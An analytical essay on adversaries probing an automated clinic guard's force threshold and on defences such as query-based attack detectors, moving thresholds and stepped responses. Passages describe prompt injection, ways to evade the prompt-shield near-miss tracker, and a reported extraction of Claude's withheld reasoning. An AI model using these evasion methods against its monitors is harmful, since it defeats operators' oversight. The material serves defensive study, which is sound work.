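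Nobody seems to have measured how much such costs reduce probing, so the case for raising them is theoretical. A search costs more the more probes it takes. The drones sent over Poland cost an estimated $35,000 each. At that price, seven drones cost $245,000, which a state would hardly notice, while 50,000 would cost $1.75 billion.

Seizing the equipment makes each feint more expensive. If the police keep the van that charged the clinic's gate, the adversary needs another van to try again, not just more fuel. This works less well if the adversary steals the vans or uses a cheap dummy on wheels.

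An arrest removes the person as well as the equipment, but the police need an offence. Staging a stabbing is probably an offence, but walking quickly with a hand in a jacket probably isn't. Arrests therefore make the later, bolder probes riskier but add almost no risk to the mild ones.

An exclusion zone helps limit mild probes. If a court has banned a man from the street, he breaks the order by entering it, whatever his threat score. The police can remove him before he gets close enough to test the machine, and he learns nothing about its threshold from being removed. The ban works much better against daily harassers than against strangers paid to walk up to the door once. A mistaken ban could keep a patient from her treatment, so she needs a quick way to appeal.

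The owner could also investigate every incident in which the machine used force. In the halving search for a threshold of 70, the machine used force in response to four of the seven probes, so the adversary would have to get four people through questioning without any of them naming him. He could try to overwhelm the investigators with staged incidents, just as he could use up a cap on responses. But delaying an investigation leaves nobody unprotected, so the owner can tolerate a backlog.

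### Delayed, uniform and hidden responses

The owner can also let people approach as often as they like but make sure they learn less each time, by hiding or delaying the lights, the warnings and the calls to the police. Force can't be hidden from the person it hits, and it can't be postponed.

A silent call to the police reveals nothing until they arrive. If they visit the man at home a week later instead of coming to the gate, he can't use the result of today's approach to plan tomorrow's. Finding the score at which the machine calls them would then take him seven weeks if he halved the range with each probe. He could finish in two weeks by making 18 probes instead of seven. Nine people whose approaches score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 would narrow the answer to ten positions in the first week, and nine more approaches would settle it in the second. But a delayed visit is useful only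 if the man has already done all the harm he was going to do. If he is still following a patient to her car, the police need to come immediately.

Uniform responses give away even less. If the machine switches on the same light and speaks the same sentence whenever anyone comes within ten metres, whatever their threat score, a prober learns nothing about the score from the light or the sentence. However, patients who hear the sentence at every visit will soon stop listening, and a patient whose behaviour is close to setting off the machine would get no sign that this visit is different.

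In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that the provider of an online classifier add random noise to the scores it returns to a suspicious customer, instead of banning them. A customer suspected by mistake then gets worse service but keeps access, so the provider can act on suspicion more often. A customer can average fresh noise away by repeating a query, and Wang and colleagues prove a minimum number of repetitions needed to do so. The proof covers only the scores for a single input, and they acknowledge that somebody who combines answers about many different inputs may not face the same limit. Stronger noise also changes some of the labels, which the clinic can't accept.

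Attackers may also recover what a provider has withheld. Claude's interface returns a coded reference to the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into the reasoning text. Anthropic has since added further protections. Withholding may be more secure at the clinic, since a man in the street cannot question the machine about a silent call, although he can still infer the call if he sees the police car.

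The warning that force is about to follow is the hardest to withhold. If it always comes 5 points below the threshold, a harasser can walk slowly forward, stop when he hears it, and learn how far that kind of approach can go in one attempt without meeting force. Without the warning, he would have to risk a broken arm to find the limit, but a father running after his toddler would face the same risk. Starting the warning earlier on some days would make the limit harder for the harasser to find and still give the father time to stop.

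## Recognising a probing campaign

Probe detection means recognising from a sequence of encounters that someone is searching for the threshold for a response. A single probe is hard to recognise, because plenty of harmless people walk quickly towards a door with a hand in their jacket. The owner can ask a court to ban a man from the clinic's street only if somebody has noticed that he is probing the machine.

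The owner has one advantage here because it can read the score for each approach in the machine's records, while the adversary has to guess. In the halving search for a threshold of 70, the scores were 50, 75, 62, 69, 72, 71 and 70.

Someone reading these records might first notice that several encounters are nearly identical. The last four scores lie within three points of each other, and if the man varies only how close he comes to the door, all seven approaches are otherwise the same. An unusual share of his approaches also score close to the threshold. Suppose that only 1 in 500 ordinary approaches scores between 60 and 80, nearly always in the low sixties. Six of his seven approaches score in that range. Finally, the scores converge. The gaps between successive scores are 25, 13, 7, 3, 1 and 1, and he goes higher whenever the machine did nothing and lower whenever it used force.

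Few ordinary visitors would produce all of this, but some produce part of it. A patient with a movement disorder may score 62 at every appointment. The harassers who stand in the doorway every morning, scoring 65, are also close to the threshold, but they have already found it and stopped searching.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Most research on probe detection concerns attacks on image classifiers. An attacker usually has to try hundreds or thousands of small changes to a picture before the classifier mislabels it, so his queries resemble each other far more than ordinary customers' do. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive attack pictures were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photographs.

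A year earlier, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, had proposed a "stateful" detector, which keeps a record of each customer's queries instead of judging each query alone. A neural network turns every picture into a list of 256 numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. The detector calculates the average distance between a new picture's list and the 50 closest lists from the same account. If that distance is too small, it raises an alarm, and the service can close the account. Chen and colleagues set the cutoff so that only 0.1 per cent of the ordinary pictures in their training set would raise an alarm.

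Two existing attacks on this system always succeeded in the end, but one needed about 14,700 queries and set off 288 alarms on average, and the other needed about 325,000 queries and set off 6,377. An attacker who lost his account at every alarm would therefore need hundreds or thousands of accounts. Both attacks set off one alarm for every 51 queries, which is close to the detector's maximum rate because it needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison. The detector therefore recognises long attacks very well, but it would never detect a search that ends after seven probes.

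Li and colleagues' detector, Blacklight, needs only one earlier picture to match a new one against, and it compares queries from all accounts. It first rounds each pixel's value so that tiny changes disappear. It then cuts the picture into overlapping strips of 20 or 50 pixels, turns each strip into a number with a scrambling function that is hard to reverse, and keeps 50 of these numbers as the picture's fingerprint. If more than 25 of the 50 match the fingerprint of any earlier picture, Blacklight flags the new one.

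Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on each of four classifiers. It detected every attack before it succeeded. On average, detection took 2 to 7 queries for four of the attacks and 19 to 48 for the fifth. Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary test pictures. When it also rejected the queries it had flagged, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries.

Blacklight did less well against short attacks. Li and colleagues kept only 10 evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack to imitate a much more efficient attacker. Blacklight detected at least 91 per cent of the shortened attacks for three attack types, but only 48 and 31 per cent for the other two. Ten-query attacks on image classifiers are hypothetical, but at the clinic an attacker would need fewer than ten probes.

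A looser definition of "similar" flags more attacks but also more innocent customers. In one test, Li and colleagues let attackers make changes four times as large as usual, and Blacklight caught 40 per cent of attacks of one type. When they required only 15 matching numbers instead of 25, it caught 95 per cent, but false alarms rose from practically none to 0.74 per cent of ordinary pictures. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues analyse this trade-off mathematically and derive upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of such detectors. They note that designers usually pick the similarity cutoff by hand, based on what works in tests.

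Attackers who adapt to these detectors have also evaded them, as Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Markov Games*.

### The same street every day

Similarity is a poor signal of probing when harmless inputs are also similar. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, gave Blacklight sequences of 50 successive camera stills in which the background hardly changed. Blacklight flagged all 100 of these harmless sequences in tests with one classifier and 96 of 100 with another. When Lee and colleagues adjusted it to flag none of them, it caught only 53 and 41 of 100 attacks, respectively.

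Lee and colleagues' own method first collects similar pictures, much as Blacklight does, and then checks the classifier's answers in order. An attacker chooses each picture based on the answers to earlier ones, so the classifier's confidence in the original label tends to drift during the attack. With camera stills, Lee and colleagues expect it to go up and down without a pattern. To detect the difference, they use the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test of whether earlier values in a series help to predict later ones. The method flagged all 100 attacks and none of the camera sequences.

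It did slightly worse when Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 7,000 harmless pictures, 2,000 of which were camera stills. The new method raised no false alarms on small pictures, and its false-alarm rate on larger ones averaged 6 per cent. The paper's summary gives 6 per cent as the maximum, but the rate reached 9 per cent for one attack. Blacklight's false-alarm rate averaged 31 per cent on small pictures and 42 per cent on larger ones. The new method needed about 20 queries to detect an attack on small pictures and 45 on larger ones, and it can't judge a sequence of fewer than 15 queries.

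The clinic's machine looks at the same door, the same pavement and many of the same people every day, so a detector like Blacklight would raise alarms almost constantly. Even if the owner had it ignore the background and compare only people's behaviour, it would flag a patient with a weekly appointment before a man running a halving search. The patient makes 26 nearly identical approaches in half a year, while the man makes seven, and the first few differ widely. Similarity is a useful signal for images because the attacker's altered picture has to look like the original. The man at the gate can vary his approaches as much as he likes, as long as he can still compare the results.

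The order of the scores would help to clear the patient, since hers should go up and down without a pattern. But the owner would have to decide what counts as one encounter, because almost everyone's score may rise within a single visit as they approach the door, and a detector that examined every still would register this as drift. He could avoid this by recording only the highest score from each approach. Some harmless drift would remain. For example, a patient recovering from a knee operation may move more normally every week, and everyone may score a little higher as the autumn evenings get darker.

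### Queries that lie on a line

Watermark researchers looked for signs of a search that don't depend on similarity. *Are you threatening me?* (Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, 2014) proposed a metadetector, a second detector that watches the queries sent to the watermark detector. One version looks for an unusual number of queries close to the watermark detector's boundary. The other looks for line searches, a way of finding that boundary that nearly all such attacks use.

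In a line search, a pirate takes one picture that contains the watermark and one that doesn't, and blends them half and half. If the detector still finds the watermark, he uses more of the unmarked picture in the next blend. Otherwise, he uses less. This is the clinic's halving search, except that he varies the proportions of the blend instead of the threat score. Each blend is a weighted average of the same two pictures, so anyone who has those two can nearly predict it, whereas nobody could predict an ordinary photograph from two unrelated ones.

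*Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*, by Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, describes a test for line searches. It measures how strongly each pair of queries in a batch varies together and records the results in a covariance matrix. If one query is almost a mixture of the others, the matrix's smallest eigenvalue falls close to zero. In a simulation with signals of 400 values each, the paper's metadetectors could find a line search of only three queries among 297 unrelated decoys added by the attacker.

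The method worked less well on real pictures. Tondi and colleagues cut photographs into small blocks and compared ordinary batches of eight queries with attacked batches, in which four of the eight lay on a line. They measured how much the results for the two kinds differed, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to about 0.69 (no overlap). One of their methods scored between 0.15 and 0.26, depending on block size, so many batches would have been hard to classify. Larger blocks gave better results, but they had chosen small ones partly to make the task difficult.

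Their theory explains why size matters. For an idealised metadetector that knows which combination of queries to check, three queries on a line remain detectable in a batch of N as long as

N < e^((L − 1) × (1 − 1/R)² / 4),

where L is the number of values in each query and R compares the natural variation between queries with the noise in the pirate's blends. The table applies the formula with R = 10, as in the simulation.

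| Values in each query | Largest batch in which the line is sure to show |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 20,000 |
| 20 | 46 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 |

A batch of two can't contain three queries. The formula strictly holds only for very long signals, so the lower rows show the trend, not exact limits. Three random pictures with thousands of values each almost never lie on a straight line. But a threat score is a single number, so any three scores lie on the same line, and a line search at the clinic looks the same as any three visits.

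The owner could instead apply the test to the separate measurements behind the score, such as speed, distance and hand position. If the machine records five of them, the bottom row of the table applies.

### Nine real alarms out of 209

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if probing is rare. Suppose the machine records 10,000 approaches, of which 10 are probes, and a detector catches 90 per cent of probes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other approaches. It raises 9 real alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 23 is real.

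In general, if p is the share of approaches that are probes, d the share of probes that the detector catches and f the share of harmless approaches that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

The false-alarm rate f has a far larger effect than d, because catching all ten probes instead of nine would add only one real alarm. The table keeps d at 90 per cent and uses false-alarm rates from the image tests. Those rates are per picture or sequence of pictures, so the table shows only how much the false-alarm rate matters and can't be used to predict how these detectors would perform at a gate.

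| False-alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | The cutoff that Chen and colleagues chose | 10 | 47% |
| 0.74% | Blacklight with the looser cutoff | 74 | 11% |
| 2% | The example above | 200 | 4% |
| 6% | Lee and colleagues' method, larger pictures | 599 | 1.5% |
| 42% | Blacklight on the same pictures | 4,196 | 0.2% |

A detection rate of 90 per cent is also optimistic. None of the similarity detectors can recognise an attacker's first query, and a search at the clinic may involve only six more queries.

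The owner could do better by waiting for a second alarm about the same person. Before any alarm, the odds that an approach is a probe are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies those odds by d/f = 0.90/0.02 = 45, to about 1 to 22. A second, independent alarm would multiply them by 45 again, to about 2 to 1 in favour of probing. But the alarms are unlikely to be independent, because whatever made the detector flag a harmless patient once will probably make it flag her at the next appointment too.

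The harm from 200 false alarms depends on the response to them. If a member of staff spends ten minutes on each recording, 209 alarms take about 35 hours, or 21 minutes a day, which is manageable for a clinic that has received threats. If an alarm makes the machine treat a visitor as more dangerous, about 200 of the 209 alarms will lead it to mistreat somebody harmless.

### A handful of events in three months

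A search for one threshold is much harder to detect than an attack on an image classifier because it needs so few probes. Of the 10,000 approaches in 100 days, about 20 harmless ones score between 60 and 80, and a halving search adds six more. The number of harmless ones would vary by four or five between 100-day periods anyway, so a total of 26 isn't unusual.

The same six approaches would stand out if they came within one week. The owner would expect one or two scores in that range among 700 approaches, and would see six or more by chance in only about one week in 300. The owner can therefore detect a fast search from the totals, but not a slow one.

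If the machine recognises the man's face, even a slow search is suspicious, because hardly any visitor comes that close to the threshold six times. Connecting the approaches is harder if several people share them or spread them over several sites. Suppose 50 clinics use the same threshold and each receives at most one probe. Together they would record about 1,000 harmless scores between 60 and 80 in 100 days, with a normal variation of about 30, so six more would not stand out. Pooling the records could help an analyst connect the probes, but it also produces 50 times as many coincidences to rule out.

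Force leaves a clearer trace, so an owner who investigates every use of it needs no detector for the probes that trigger it. But an adversary who can accept only one loss will trigger force only once. If he raises his approaches one point at a time, he makes 11 between 60 and 70, and a detector that links them has a good chance of identifying the campaign. If he only needs to locate the threshold within a five-point band, he can make three approaches, at 60, 65 and 70. The first two draw no force and look unusual only in light of what follows.

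The narrowing pattern is also less clear in practice, because a man at the gate can't choose his exact score. If his scores vary by five points in either direction, the last gaps of 3, 1 and 1 can't be distinguished from random variation.

To connect events over months, the owner must keep recognisable records of everyone who comes to the door for that long. Li and colleagues suggest clearing Blacklight's fingerprints every day or two. That schedule suits a defence against attacks that send thousands of queries in a few hours, but a clinic that followed it would delete the record of each daily probe before the next one arrived. Chen and colleagues mention the privacy risk of storing customers' pictures longer than necessary. The risk is greater at a clinic whose patients are targets for harassment, because harassers would want to steal a long record of the patients' faces and visits.

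### Reports of suspected probing

Security staff also look for probing, but without threat scores. The US government's standard for suspicious-activity reports has a category for testing or probing security. A guard who sees somebody try one door after another and then leave can report it in that category. An analyst who receives reports from several sites may see a pattern that no single guard could.

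People can also add facts that aren't in a machine's records. A receptionist may know that the man who keeps running to the door is always late for his dialysis, or that the stranger with his hand in his jacket asked a nurse last week when the machine "goes off". One such fact may settle a case that many scores could not. However, staff notice some strangers more readily than others, so a report may reflect their distrust of a person more than what that person did.

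People face the same base-rate problem as machines. The checkpoint incidents in Iraq and the drone sightings in the Netherlands suggest that frightened or watchful people often see a danger that nobody can confirm, although they don't measure how well people recognise probing.

To find out whether reports of probing predict attacks, a researcher would need to know how many reports preceded an attack at the same place, and how many attacks had no earlier report there. Attacks are rare, so even ten years of records might contain only a few. Police work that prevents attacks would also distort the result. If officers question a man who is testing a building's security and he gives up his plan, the records contain a report and no attack, as they would if he had been a lost tourist.

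Some probes leave nothing to report. The September 11 hijackers reportedly took test flights, on which they only had to buy tickets, board and sit quietly until the plane landed.

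## Rules that change in answer to probing

An owner who suspects that someone is probing the clinic's machine could change the rule. A moving threshold is a trigger threshold that shifts in response to earlier encounters. It may fall after suspicious approaches, so the machine acts sooner, or rise after false alarms, so it acts later. Armed forces also shift their thresholds, as Romania did when its pilots began shooting down drones after one had hit a block of flats.

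### A detector that tightens after near-misses

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes prompt-shield, a free program whose blocking threshold can fall in response to probing. The program looks for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker puts in an e-mail or web page so that a language model reading it will obey the attacker instead of its operator. It scores each text from 0 to 1 and normally blocks those that score 0.70 or higher. Someone searching for that limit tends to send many texts that score just below it, so an optional part of the program, the fatigue tracker, records these near-misses for each source.

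The record is a running average in which recent texts weigh most. Suppose each new text counts for a tenth:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × x,

where x is 1 for a near-miss and 0 for anything else. Four near-misses in a row then take the average from 0 to 0.10, 0.19, 0.27 and 0.34. Once it passes a set level (0.3 in Munirathinam's test) and the source has sent a minimum number of texts, the program lowers the threshold for that source. The threshold goes back up after a set time without another near-miss.

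In the test, the program let through ten texts from one source that each scored 0.65. It then blocked an eleventh text from that source that scored 0.63, but let through a text from another source that also scored 0.63.

This is the developer's own integration test, which checks that the parts of the program work together. It doesn't show how often the tracker would catch real probers or punish harmless users. Munirathinam tested two of the program's other detectors against 20 attacks each, rewritten to exploit knowledge of how the detector works. The detectors had caught 19 and 20 of the original attacks, but neither caught any of the rewritten ones. The tracker hasn't been tested against such attacks. Munirathinam assumes that an attacker could read the program's code and thresholds but couldn't see the running average for his own source. The attacker could probably work it out, though,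 because he knows what he sent and can score it on his own copy of the program.

The clinic could copy this design. It could count a score from 60 to 69 as a near-miss, and lower the threshold from 70 to 60 for anyone who has made at least four approaches and whose average passes 0.3. A man who raises his score one point at a time would lower his threshold with his approaches at 60, 61, 62 and 63. He would then meet force at 64 and wrongly conclude that the limit is 64.

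The halving search still gets the right answer. Only two of its seven scores, 62 and 69, are near-misses, so the average never goes above 0.19. Each harasser who stands in the doorway with a score of 65 would meet force on the fifth morning, unless he also walks harmlessly up to the door and away three times between one morning's harassment and the next. Those visits would keep his average just below 0.3 indefinitely.

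### Who meets the lowered threshold

When prompt-shield wrongly blocks a text, somebody loses an e-mail, but a mistaken use of force can hurt someone. If the threshold for force falls in response to probing, an adversary has a new way to hurt people, because he can probe until the threshold drops and force is then used against somebody else who crosses it.

Suppose a machine can't tell visitors apart and keeps one threshold for everyone. Before the clinic opens, four accomplices approach one after another, each scoring 65. The machine doesn't use force against them because they stay below the threshold, and the design counts only such approaches. The threshold drops to 60 and they leave. At nine o'clock, a father sprints after his toddler and scores 62. The machine knocks him down, though it would have let him pass the day before.

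By the earlier figure, about 20 harmless approaches in 100 days score between 60 and 80, so a machine with its threshold at 60 would hurt a harmless person about once every five days. An adversary can easily keep the threshold there, because it rises again only after a period without near-misses. If that period is a day, walking to the door once a day is enough. The lower threshold also helps the rival with the camera, whose staged fight now has to score only 60.

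Harassers can get around separate thresholds for each person by influencing how someone else behaves, even though the second source in Munirathinam's test was unaffected. If they crowd a patient every morning until she runs for the door with her arms up, she scores 62 four times. The machine then lowers her threshold and uses force on her on the fifth morning.

The reasoning behind tightening is also doubtful. Each near-miss is an encounter in which the machine judged that force was not justified. Ten of them may be good evidence that a man is planning something, but they are poor evidence that he is attacking anybody now, which is what the exception rule is about. Past violence, such as stabbing a patient last week, is a reason to give the same fast walk a higher score today.

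### Tightening everything except force

The owner could let suspicion change only the milder responses and keep the threshold for force at 70, whatever has happened before. After four near-misses, the machine might call a human guard at a score of 35 instead of 50, ask people to stop and explain why they are there, and send its recordings to someone for review.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, suggest something similar for a military robot. If it isn't certain enough that somebody is a legitimate target, it can take steps to become more certain instead of "shooting first and asking questions later".

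Under this rule, the father at nine o'clock has to explain himself to a guard, and the harassed patient gets a witness, which she needed anyway. The accomplices who got the rule tightened have brought a guard to the door, so abusing it mostly works against them.

Harassers can still do some damage. Four people a morning could keep the guard busy at the front while a fifth tries the back. Patients who have to account for themselves may stop coming, which is what the harassers want. Warnings can also change the behaviour the machine is scoring, because a confused patient may run from a sudden shout. The machine shouldn't treat a startled reaction to its own warning as a sign of attack, although an attacker could then pretend to be startled.

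The owner can deal with most of this by hiring a second guard or apologising, but neither would undo a broken arm. That is a strong reason to keep the use of force out of the part of the rule that changes in response to probing.

### The alarms before October 1973

In 1973, Egypt repeatedly called up reserves and released them, and Israel went on alert in the spring for a war that didn't come. When Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, they surprised Israel, although it had watched them prepare. One explanation is that the earlier false alarms had raised Israel's threshold for responding.

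Azar Gat gives this explanation some support in a 2024 paper for INSS, an Israeli security institute. He names a "cry wolf" syndrome among the causes of the surprise, because no country in a long conflict can stay fully alert every day. He quotes a comparison by Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1973, between a red parrot that predicts war every day and a blue parrot that never does. The blue parrot is right for thousands of days, and Zeira asks which of them you would believe. But the share of correct forecasts is a bad measure of a warning system. If war breaks out on one day in 2,000, the blue parrot is right 99.95 per cent of the time without ever giving a warning.

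The spring alarm may not have been false. According to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir*, Egypt and Syria had intended to attack in the spring of 1973, but Soviet pressure held them back. The intelligence assessment that April was that they would not go to war, despite the signs on the ground. When no war came, this strengthened the belief that Israel's army deterred them, and in September military intelligence dismissed similar signs as false alarms.

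The clinic's machine could go wrong in the same way. If a man comes to the gate with a gun under his coat, sees the lights go on and leaves, the records show an alarm but no attack. If the machine raised its threshold after every such entry, each attack it deterred would make it slower to act.

Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, disputes that Israel's leaders failed to see the attack coming. On 24 September a general reported that Syrian tanks were massing by the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, visited the front two days later and came to believe war there was imminent. Syria's increase in anti-aircraft missile batteries covering the Heights, from one in January to 31, convinced him most. By 5 October Israel had increased its tanks there from 70 to 188, but Syria had moved 850 into position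 to attack.

Israel was slower to recognise the threat from Egypt. Zeira took the build-up along the Suez Canal for an exercise that would last until 7 October, and Dayan at first accepted this. From 29 September, Israeli intelligence saw activity that didn't fit an exercise, such as the largest stockpiling of ammunition yet reported. Dayan changed his mind only on the evening of 4 October, after reports that Soviet aircraft had arrived to evacuate the families of Soviet advisers.

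In Ben-Zvi's account, Israel's leaders still underestimated Arab strength. They doubted that Egypt could make good use of its new Soviet weapons, and they expected the regular army and the air force to hold both fronts while the reserves mobilised. Prime Minister Golda Meir turned down a request for full mobilisation. She authorised a large-scale one less than five hours before the war began.

Other accounts also look beyond the intelligence service. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) credits the chief of staff, David Elazar, with a clear approach to managing risk, and notes that he put the regular army on high alert the day before the attack. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* blames the political leadership for the wrong decision. It also remarks that false alarms could be unbearable for Israel, which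 suggests a cause of delay other than fatigue. A government may believe a warning as firmly as ever and still hesitate because acting on it would again take reservists away from their jobs.

Alarm fatigue fits the Egyptian front better than the Syrian one. It may explain why Israel kept believing that Egypt was only holding an exercise for five days after the first contrary signs, but a settled view that Egypt was too weak to attack would also explain this. Alarm fatigue doesn't explain why leaders who by then expected a war thought they could meet it with so few troops.

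The comparison with a guard machine is loose, since Israel was deciding whether to get ready, not whether to shoot. It does suggest that an owner should raise a threshold only when he knows what caused the false alarms. If one courier always runs to the door, the machine can learn to expect that courier. It shouldn't conclude that people who run are harmless. (Somebody will then try borrowing the courier's jacket.)

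### A robot that disarms itself

A machine has a better reason for restraint after hurting the wrong person than after false alarms. The "ethical adaptor", which builds on 2009 work by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleague Patrick Ulam, restricts a military robot's weapons when its attacks do more harm than it predicted. It does this using a number they call "guilt", though they don't claim that the robot feels guilt.

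Before firing, the robot estimates the damage to civilians, friendly troops and buildings. Afterwards it compares the estimate with reports from its sensors and people on the ground. If the damage is significantly worse than expected, the robot's guilt value rises. Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel also raises it. The value never falls during a mission unless an operator intervenes. As it passes a series of set levels, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first. At the maximum it loses them all until a review takes place or an operator overrides the restriction and takes responsibility. It can still be used for reconnaissance.

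Arkin and colleagues tried this in a simulation, with a maximum of 100 and weights that they chose arbitrarily. A robot helicopter drops a guided bomb, expecting no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two and badly damages a building. Each death counts for 1, underestimating the civilian deaths by one level counts for 50, and underestimating the structural damage by one level counts for 25. The designers multiply the total by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

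0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

The robot can no longer use its bombs, so it attacks the next target with missiles. More civilians die, guilt reaches the maximum, and the robot also loses its missiles and gun. On a high-importance mission, the multiplier would be 0.5, and the first attack would add only 38.5 to guilt.

Staged harm could probably disarm such a robot, though this is an inference from the rules, since Arkin and his co-authors don't discuss an enemy who tries it. Friendly casualties have infinite weight, so one friendly soldier who appears to have died in the robot's attack raises its guilt to the maximum. The enemy would first have to get the robot to fire, perhaps at a decoy, because it assesses damage only after its own attacks. He could then lay out a body in the right uniform or report one over a captured radio. Faking civilian deaths would take longer. If each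 of three attacks seemed to kill one civilian whom the robot hadn't expected, and each mistake counted as one level, they would add 3 × 0.75 × (1 + 50), or about 115, to its guilt. An enemy willing to get civilians killed could instead hide real ones at the target.

An operator can restore the weapons, but to do so he must take responsibility for a robot that seems to have just killed someone on his own side. The minutes he spends deciding may give the enemy enough time.

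How much this matters depends on who relies on the robot. Arkin and colleagues want uncertainty to make the robot less destructive. That is sensible for one sent out to hunt, because civilians near its targets are safer if it stops. But if the clinic's machine disarms itself because an actor fell over screaming, the patients are unprotected that night. The clinic could use part of the design by having its machine respond to an apparent injury by giving up its most harmful means of force, keeping the milder ones, and immediately calling somebody to examine the person on the ground.

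### Responses that rise in steps

The owner can also keep the same thresholds but make finding them less useful to an adversary. The threshold at 70 is useful to find because the response jumps there from warnings to force. The table shows a version of the machine whose response rises in steps. The last column is a guess at how much of the harassment still works.

| Threat score | What the machine does | Share of the harassment that still works |
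|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | Nothing | All |
| 30 to 44 | Asks the person to stop and say why they have come | All |
| 45 to 59 | Calls a human guard and locks the inner door | Half |
| 60 to 69 | Moves between the person and whoever they are facing | A fifth |
| 70 or more | Holds the person until the police arrive | None |

Harassers who know every step would now choose a score of 44. At 59 they would do only about 30 points of harm, half their score, and at 69 only about 14, compared with 69 under the old rule. They still benefit from finding the line at 45, because going from 44 to 45 halves the harm they do. But they lose far less by misjudging it than they did by misjudging the line at 70.

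More steps would reduce the value of precision further. Suppose the share that works shrinks steadily, from all of the harassment at a score of 0 to none at 70. The harm done at a score of s is then

s × (1 − s/70),

which is highest at 35, where it comes to 17.5 points. At 30 or 40 it is still 17.1, so a harasser who misses the best score by five points loses about 2 per cent of the effect. Real responses can't rise quite so smoothly, because a door is either locked or open.

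Steps also give a prober more to observe. Under the old rule, a man who could accept only one loss needed 70 approaches to reach the threshold for force, if he ignored the lights and warnings. With the steps in the table, he can judge from the milder responses how close he is to force. If he knows that they always come in the same order and at least ten points apart, he can safely climb ten points at a time until the machine steps in front of him at 60. He then goes up one point at a time and meets force at 70, on his sixteenth approach.

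This hardly helps the harassers, who no longer find a score of 69 attractive, but it helps the rival who wants to provoke the machine. He needs to know what kind of scene will reach 70, and he can learn that from the steps. To stop him, the owner needs a condition that a convincing scene can't satisfy.

### Signs that are hard to fake

A sign of danger is hard to fake if an adversary would have to give up a lot to produce it, whereas a real emergency produces it anyway. The signs that convinced Dayan in 1973 were of this kind. An army on exercise also moves tanks, but it has no reason to make its ally fly families home. Syria had also placed its missile batteries at the front instead of around Damascus, which a country worried about its capital would be unlikely to do for show. However, the most reliable signs tend to come late. News of the Soviet aircraft evacuating the families reached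 Dayan less than two days before the attack. At the clinic, the best evidence of a stabbing is a wound, which appears only after someone has been stabbed.

The owner can instead discourage false alarms by requiring anyone who calls for the machine's help to speak to the police once the danger is over. A real victim would usually do that anyway. Two accomplices staging an attack with a prop knife would still get a response the first time, but they could do this only once or twice before somebody recognised them.

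Independent confirmation requires a second source to agree before the machine uses force. Suppose three detectors make unrelated errors, and each wrongly reports an attack in 1 per cent of harmless scenes and recognises 95 per cent of real attacks.

| What the rule requires | Harmless scenes that lead to force | Real attacks that it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 100 | 95% |
| Both of two detectors | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
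| Any two of three | About 1 in 3,400 | 99% |

Requiring two of three cameras to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed emergencies than relying on one, but only when errors are accidental. One theatre knife can fool all three cameras at once. Protecting against deliberate deception requires a second source with information the cameras don't have. For example, a guard who has walked over can see that the victim is laughing, and a receptionist may remember both men from last week.

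Arkin and colleagues' robot fires only if it is certain enough of the target, no prohibition applies, its orders require an attack, and the expected damage is proportionate. In one simulated mission, it finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it may fire. It holds back because it treats the cemetery as a protected cultural site. The rule has no single score for a prober to search for, but he may not need to search, because the prohibitions come from the laws of war, which anybody can read. Soldiers who know those laws could choose to meet in cemeteries.

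Confirmation also takes time, and an adversary may be able to prevent it. If the machine uses force whenever nobody answers its call, the rival can cut the telephone line before staging his fight. If it never uses force without an answer, an attacker can cut the line before a real stabbing. The stepped machine limits the damage in the second case because it can lock the door and put itself in the way without asking anyone, and has to wait for the guard only before holding somebody. An attacker can still work out how long he has by timing how long the guard usually takes to arrive.
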